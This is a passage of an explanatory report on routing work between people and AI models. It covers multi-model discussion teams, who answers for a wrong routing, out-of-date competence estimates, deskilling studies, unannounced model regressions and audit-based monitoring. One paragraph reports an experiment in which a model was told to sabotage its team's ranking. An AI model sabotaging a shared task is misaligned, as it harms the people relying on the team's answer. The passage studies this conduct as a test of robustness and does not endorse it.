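| Team of four experts | 16.2 | 19.1 | 1.8 |

The researchers divide the team's shortfall into two parts:

Failure to identify = error of uninformed team − error of informed team

Failure to follow = error of informed team − error of expert alone

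The failure to identify the expert was −0.3 on the Moon task, 1.2 on the sea task and about 1.5 on the president task. The failure to follow the expert was 10.6, 10.6 and about 2. So telling the team who the expert was made almost no difference on the two survival tasks, but removed more than two-fifths of the shortfall on the president task. The team of four experts did about as well as one expert, so discussion alone did not cause the errors.

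In the transcripts, the models seemed to look for a middle position instead of accepting the expert's ranking. In one Moon task discussion, a model wanted to move a portable heater up to seventh place. The expert objected that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another model then proposed eighth place as a compromise. In the Moon and president tasks, teams that compromised more had larger errors (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams whose members deferred more had smaller ones (−0.44 and −0.68). In the sea task, the pattern was similar but not statistically significant. These are only correlations, and Pappu and colleagues have not tested their suggestion that training models to be agreeable causes the behavior.

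Stronger instructions helped a little. An automatic search for the best prompt reduced the error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The winning prompt said that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly, which would make the team's discussion unnecessary.

The researchers also tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The expert on each question was a model that had answered it correctly or, if none had, the model with the best overall score.

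| | MMLU Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without discussion | 83% | 73% | 44% | 14% | 61% |
| Team that did not know who the expert was | 86% | 76% | 51% | 28% | 63% |
| Best single model | 86.5% | 78% | 52% | 29% | 73.5% |
| Team that knew who the expert was | 86% | 83% | 60% | 36% | 75% |
| Oracle router | 91.8% | 88.8% | 62.3% | 47.5% | 79% |

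The paper's headline result is that teams lose 6.3% to 41.1% compared with their "best member", which here means an oracle router that can choose a different model for every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the loss is (47.5 − 28) / 47.5 = 41.1%. Uninformed teams were within 2 points of the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, and with 100 questions such small differences mean little. The team did much worse only on MATH-500, by 10.5 points.

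The abstract also attributes the 41.1% loss to teams that knew who the expert was, but it comes from teams that did not know. Informed teams had losses of between 3.7% and 24.2%, and they beat the best single model on four benchmarks. On three benchmarks, knowing the expert closed more than half of the gap to the oracle router. The evidence that models can't follow an expert therefore comes mainly from the ranking tasks. Stronger models may be better at following an expert, or it may be easier to adopt one answer than a ranking of 15 items.

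Real teams would not have this information, because the researchers chose the expert after seeing which models were right. The results for uninformed teams are therefore a better guide for an office. Discussion clearly worked better than a simple vote, particularly on Humanity's Last Exam, where it doubled the score. But if the office can find out which model is best, having four models talk for four rounds is a waste of money when the team does no better than that model alone.

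On the ranking tasks, which used teams of two, four and eight models, larger teams tended to have larger shortfalls, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.59. Pappu and colleagues attribute this to pressure to compromise and the difficulty of coordinating more members. A simpler explanation is that each team had one expert, which made up half of a team of two but only an eighth of a team of eight. Keeping the proportion of experts constant as teams grow would show whether size itself is a problem.

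The habit of compromising may help protect a team from sabotage. When the researchers gave one model the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results got only slightly worse, perhaps because the team diluted the saboteur's influence as it does an expert's. The evidence is thin, because the experiment had three runs per condition and no comparison with teams that defer readily. It also did not test a saboteur that the others believe to be the expert, which would be the most dangerous case.

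### Choosing an arrangement

A fixed rule is the best choice for an office that handles many similar cases, can score them in advance, and eventually learns how they turned out. The claims office meets all three conditions when it separates routine claims from unusual ones. A fixed rule can also be tested in a randomized trial, as the Swedish rule was, before everyone has to rely on it.

A person should have a say when they know something the rule can't take into account, such as which repair firms are honest. The office can test whether this helps by letting reviewers request exceptions and granting a random half of the requests. Suppose reviewer A asks to take over 200 claims that the rule gives to the model. If A gets 95 of the 100 granted claims right and the model gets 80 of the 100 refused claims right, A's requests are worth granting. If the model also gets 95 right, A is probably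 choosing claims for some other reason, like the radiologists who preferred their old zoom function.

Without such a test, a reviewer's choices may be no better than random. For example, if B could pass half of the unusual claims to A, B's judgment would help the office only if B passed on the tangled claims more often than the simple ones.

Discussion makes the most sense when nobody knows who is best, the case is worth several people's time, and members can prove their points to each other. Everyone should write down an answer first, as the models did. This preserves a correct minority opinion, and after enough cases the written answers show who is usually right. The office can then send similar claims to that person. If it still wants other opinions, it should give them to the expert as advice and let the expert decide, since a majority vote would let three weaker reviewers overrule A.

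### Who answers for a wrong routing

A bad outcome can result from a bad decision or from giving the case to the wrong decision maker, and different people may be responsible for each. Suppose a woman's mammogram gets a score of 9, and the only radiologist who reads it misses a cancer. The radiologist is responsible for the reading, but whoever set the threshold is responsible for the decision to use one reader, and should be able to show how many cancers they expected to be missed at that score. Eisemann and colleagues say that replacing double reading with AI-supported reading would first require an assessment of the legal implications, so the law may not yet settle who is responsible.

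Fixed rules make it easier to assign responsibility because the office can record the score, threshold and software version for every case. They also repeat the same mistake many times, so a named person needs the authority to change or suspend the rule. This person is especially important when an AI system does the delegating. A becomes responsible for deciding any claim the model passes to A, but no reviewer sees a claim the model wrongly keeps, so only the owner of the threshold can answer for that mistake.

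The photograph experiments suggest that people often can't tell which cases they should pass on, so blaming reviewers for keeping the wrong claims is unlikely to improve their choices. It may even push them to pass on everything difficult, which would soon use up A's time. A manager who lets reviewers choose which claims to keep, without checking how well they choose, should share the responsibility for their mistakes.

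Responsibility is least clear in a team, because each member can say they had only one vote. One person should therefore sign each decision and have the power to overrule the majority. With a team of AI models, this has to be a person outside the team. That person needs to see the models' first answers as well as the final one, because the final vote would not show whether one model had the right answer at first and changed it in response to the other three's arguments.

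## Competence estimates that go out of date

Every routing rule so far relies on past measurements of accuracy. Suppose reviewer A was right on 85% of unusual claims when the office tested everyone, but has since slipped to 65%. The router still sends A all 200 unusual claims a week, so the office gets 890 claims right instead of 930. Moving those claims to reviewer B, who is right on 70% of them, would bring the total to 900. Until someone measures A again, the office will keep getting ten fewer claims right each week than it could, and nothing in the router's log will look odd.

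Researchers call it drift when a competence estimate goes out of date. The person or the AI system may have changed, or the cases may have changed while both remain as capable as before.

### People who get worse or better

Doctors who get used to AI help may become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. They then switched it on or off depending on the date of the procedure. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

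The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

But a detection rate equals the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by the doctor's chance of finding one, so a drop of a fifth could come from the patients or the doctor. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics used the free time to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has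 no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. It is also unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to go without AI.

The figures for colonoscopies with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of the later patients, a lower rate than they had without it a few months earlier, although such software had raised detection by about 8 percentage points in earlier trials. Something therefore seems to have lowered detection both with and without the software, and a change in the patients could do that at least as easily as a loss of skill. The drop was also much larger for the five female doctors (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than for the 14 men (from 25.2% to 22.4%), though chance could explain the difference.

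A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

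| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the less experienced doctors. Most of their apparent gain after its removal disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctors had done the colonoscopies, because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. The trial is too small to be very reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a drop to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

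Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians no longer had it at all. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the software is gone. This fits a mammogram experiment, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors found fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), describes a third study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one center for three years. The doctors' detection without AI did not decline, and those who were already good at it improved. However, the research team included developers of the software, and three years of ordinary practice could have offset any skill lost to AI use.

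*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls the studies inconsistent, and Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, rates the Polish result as only a "signal", a label for findings from a single study or a design open to confounding. A temporary lapse in attention seems more likely than a lasting loss of skill, but the change in patients might explain the whole Polish result. Still, the possibility that reviewers perform worse unaided after using AI is one more reason to test them both with and without their AI assistant.

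People also learn, which makes old estimates too low. Pedersen and colleagues cite one study in which trainees' detection rates rose after about 140 supervised colonoscopies, and another in which the rates stayed level after the first 300. A newcomer's record can therefore go out of date within months. If a new reviewer gets 70 of the first 100 claims right and 86 of the next 100, their accuracy over all 200 is 78%, which is 8 points below their current level.

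Fatigue is harder to handle because it comes and goes within a day. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Suppose A is right on 95% of unusual claims early in a shift and 75% late in it. A's average of 85% is accurate, but late in the shift a colleague who has just started work and gets 80% right would be the better choice. A router can account for this only if the office records the time of each decision and how long the reviewer had been working.

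### AI systems that change behind the same name

A provider can change a model without changing its name. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had dropped from 84% to 51%.

Providers can also make a product worse without knowing it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces complaints about its coding agent to three changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the company lowered the agent's default reasoning effort on March 4 to make it faster, after internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks. On March 26, it released a change with a bug that discarded the agent's earlier reasoning. On April 16, it added an instruction to be less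 wordy, which made the agent's code worse. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by April 20.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, and the company says that neither its staff's use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. The Decoder reports that a broader set of tests eventually found a 3% drop. A customer with a few dozen results a month would have had almost no chance of noticing it.

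The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, through which customers' own software calls the models. An office that used Claude Code but tested the model through the API would have found nothing wrong.

Status pages can only partly replace testing. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), an October 27 notice to API customers, reported that the company was investigating a possible problem. It did not at first give the problem's cause or size, and "degraded performance" can mean slow responses as well as worse answers.

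When an update improves a model, a router's estimates of that model become wrong. In the earlier example, a cheap model answered 70% of customers' questions correctly for 1 cent each, and a strong one answered 90% correctly for 21 cents, so each extra right answer from the strong model cost $1. If an update raises the cheap model to 80%, each extra right answer costs $2. An office that values a right answer at $1.50 should then stop paying for the strong model, but it won't know to unless it retests the cheap one.

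A trained router may also have no estimate for a newly released model. According to Moslem and Kelleher, EmbedLLM needs retraining whenever someone adds a model, while ICL-Router needs only the new model's results on a representative set of questions. PORT sets its routing weights once, using the first part of a stream of questions, and applies them to the rest. If a model changed halfway through the stream, the weights would presumably stay the same.

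### Cases that change

An estimate can go wrong even if everyone's ability stays the same, because accuracy on a kind of case is an average over the cases in it, and the mix of cases can change. Suppose the office's 800 routine claims come with either a builder's invoice or only phone photos, and more customers start sending only photos.

| | Share last year | Share now | Model right | A right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
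| Claims with an invoice | 90% | 60% | 97% | 90% |
| Claims with photos only | 10% | 40% | 77% | 90% |

The model's accuracy on routine claims has fallen from 95% last year (0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77%) to 89% now, just below A's 90%. The office therefore gets 712 routine claims right a week instead of 760. If it corrected the estimate and moved all routine claims to A, it would get 720 right. If it gave A only the 320 claims with photos, it would get about 754 right, provided A had the time. A change in the mix is therefore a good reason to check whether one kind of case should be split into two.

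A similar problem arises when an office buys a system tested elsewhere. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when an independent evaluation found an AUROC of only 0.63. Routine use had not revealed the problem. The model may have been weak from the start instead of getting worse, but either way a router would be relying on an estimate that came from other patients.

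### Selective feedback and exploration

A router sees results only for whoever it chose, which researchers call selective feedback. This makes underestimates of competence last much longer than overestimates. If the router overrates B, it sends B claims and eventually corrects its estimate after seeing B's mistakes, but if it underrates B and sends it nothing, the estimate never changes because no new results come in.

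Suppose B takes a course and improves from 70% to 90% accuracy on unusual claims, while A stays at 85%. The router still uses the 70% estimate for B, so it continues to send every unusual claim to A. The office gets ten fewer claims right each week than it could, and new data about A can't show that B has improved.

The remedy is exploration, which means deliberately sending some cases to someone other than the apparent best. The office could send B ten randomly chosen unusual claims a week for ten weeks. If B is still at 70%, the office will make about 15 fewer right decisions over the ten weeks. If B is now at 90%, the office will make about five more during the test, and ten more a week afterwards if it moves all the unusual claims to B. With 42 weeks left in the year, the test is worthwhile if there is more than about a 4% chance that B has improved this much.

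Choosing claims at random matters here because a supervisor might otherwise pick easy ones for B. It also makes old records more useful for training a new router. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method by Tsiourvas and colleagues that learns from logs in which only one model answered each question, and corrects for how the old router chose models. No such correction can help much with a kind of question that the old router never sent to a particular model.

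The office can do some exploration without risking wrong decisions. B could judge old claims with known answers, which takes only B's time. An AI model can judge copies of claims that A is already deciding, for a few cents each, and the office can later compare its answers with the outcomes. That comparison works only if the outcome doesn't depend on A's decision. If A rejects a valid claim and the customer never appeals, the office may not learn that the model was right to accept it.

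### Deferral with busy experts and late feedback

Feedback from human experts usually arrives late, because they have other cases waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that answers a stream of questions and reports a confidence level with each answer. The system either sends the answer out or passes the question to a queue of human experts. If it sends the answer out, it never learns whether the answer was right. If it passes the question on, it learns this only when an expert reaches the question. The best rule is to defer when:

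Cost of a wrong answer × (1 − h) > review fee + cost of a longer queue

Here h is the model's accuracy at that level of confidence. Suppose a wrong answer costs $100, a review costs $10, and each waiting question costs $1 per period. The experts finish one question in half of all periods, so each question takes two periods on average. Ignoring later arrivals, a question that joins an empty queue adds $2 in waiting costs, and one that joins 14 others adds $30. The system should therefore defer answers with less than an 88% chance of being right when the queue is empty, but only those below 60% when 14 questions are waiting.

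The system doesn't know h at first and has to learn it from the experts' reviews. Using the accuracy observed so far as the estimate can go badly wrong. If the true accuracy is 70%, there is a 17% chance that the first five reviewed answers are all right. The system would then estimate 100%, send out every later answer with that confidence, and never receive the reviews that would correct the estimate.

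Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with the reviews. For a stream of 10,000 questions and n reviews without a mistake, that value is:

Lowest plausible accuracy = e^(−11.43/n)

It is 10% after five flawless reviews and reaches 88% only after about 90 of them. Until then, the system keeps sending such answers to the experts whenever the queue is empty. This is exploration again, and the threshold formula reduces it when the experts are busy.

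The researchers measure how much the system loses while learning by comparing it with one that knows every h from the start. In the worst case, the extra loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so ten times as many questions lead to about three times the extra loss. It grows more slowly if the model's accuracy at every confidence level is clearly above or below the threshold. They also prove that no method can do much better. In a test on medical exam questions with a small Qwen model, taking the queue into account helped when experts worked more slowly than questions arrived, and made no difference when they finished each question before the next one arrived.

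These results assume that the experts are always right and that the model's accuracy never changes. The second assumption makes the method risky for an office that uses a commercial model. After enough good reviews at a given confidence level, the system stops checking answers at that level. If the provider then released a worse version, the system would keep sending out those answers without getting feedback on them. An office that expects the model's accuracy to change should always keep checking some answers at every confidence level.

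Most other work on learning to defer also assumes that decision-makers stay the same. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard problem as one with fixed experts, in which only the router learns. Two 2026 papers mentioned earlier, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, begin to relax this assumption.

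### A monitoring procedure

The office can watch for all of these changes with a routine that needs little more than a spreadsheet:

1. Each week, count how many claims of each kind arrive.
2. Each month, audit a random sample of the claims that each person and each AI system decided.
3. Mix in some claims with known answers, and replace them regularly so that they resemble current work.
4. Give recent results more weight than old ones.
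5. Set in advance the number of right decisions that will trigger an alarm.
6. Test an AI system again after any change to its model, prompt, tools or settings, and on a fixed schedule in case the provider changes something without notice.
7. Keep sending a small random share of claims to people and systems that the router would not choose.

Counting claims gives the earliest warning because the office can do it without knowing the right answers. The office would notice within a week that claims with photos had risen from 80 to 320.

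For step 4, the office can multiply the weight of each month's results by 0.79 for every month that has passed, which halves the weight every three months. If A drops from a long-standing 85% to 65%, the weighted estimate falls to 75% after three months and 70% after six. A plain average over the two earlier years and those first three months would still be 83%. The weighted estimate takes more than six months to fall below B's 70%, so the office also needs an alarm that signals when to discard the old results altogether.

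Suppose the office audits 50 of A's unusual claims a month and raises an alarm if 37 or fewer are right. The table compares this with audits of only ten claims.

| A's true accuracy | 50 audits, alarm at 37 or fewer | 10 audits, alarm at 6 or fewer | 10 audits, alarm at 7 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (false alarm) | 3% | 5% | 18% |
| 75% | 49% | 22% | 47% |
| 65% | 93% | 49% | 74% |

With 50 audits, the office catches a fall to 65% in the first month 93% of the time. With ten audits, it must choose between missing half of such falls each month and raising a false alarm about every six months. If it accepts the missed falls, it takes about two months on average to catch one, and makes about 40 fewer right decisions because of the extra month. A fall to 75% is harder to catch but matters less, because A would still be better than B. The office should therefore set its alarm to detect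 a fall below the next best candidate's accuracy, and audit most heavily where two candidates are close.

With a false alarm rate of 3% a month, each person has a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. An alarm should lead to another 50 audits before anyone changes the router. If A hasn't changed, both batches will trigger the alarm about once in a thousand times, while a real fall to 65% will trigger both 87% of the time.

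The auditors also have to be reliable. If they misjudge 5% of decisions at random, A's apparent accuracy falls from 85% to 81.5% and the false alarm rate rises from 3% to 12%. Two auditors could judge each disputed claim separately, without knowing who decided it.

Catching a fall from 85% to 82% as reliably as the 50 audits catch a fall to 65% would take about 1,700 cases, which is far too many for a reviewer but manageable for an AI model. The office can store that many old claims and test the model on them every week, preferably using a fixed version if the provider offers one.

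When an alarm proves correct, comparing A's results on audits of current claims with its results on a fixed set of old claims with known answers helps to find the cause. If A does worse on both, A has probably changed. If A does worse only on current claims, the claims have probably become harder, and B may be struggling too. Like the spot checks described earlier, the comparison depends on reviewers not recognizing the test claims. Such a test would have been useful in Poland, where the clinics could have shown their doctors the same recorded colonoscopies before and after the software arrived.
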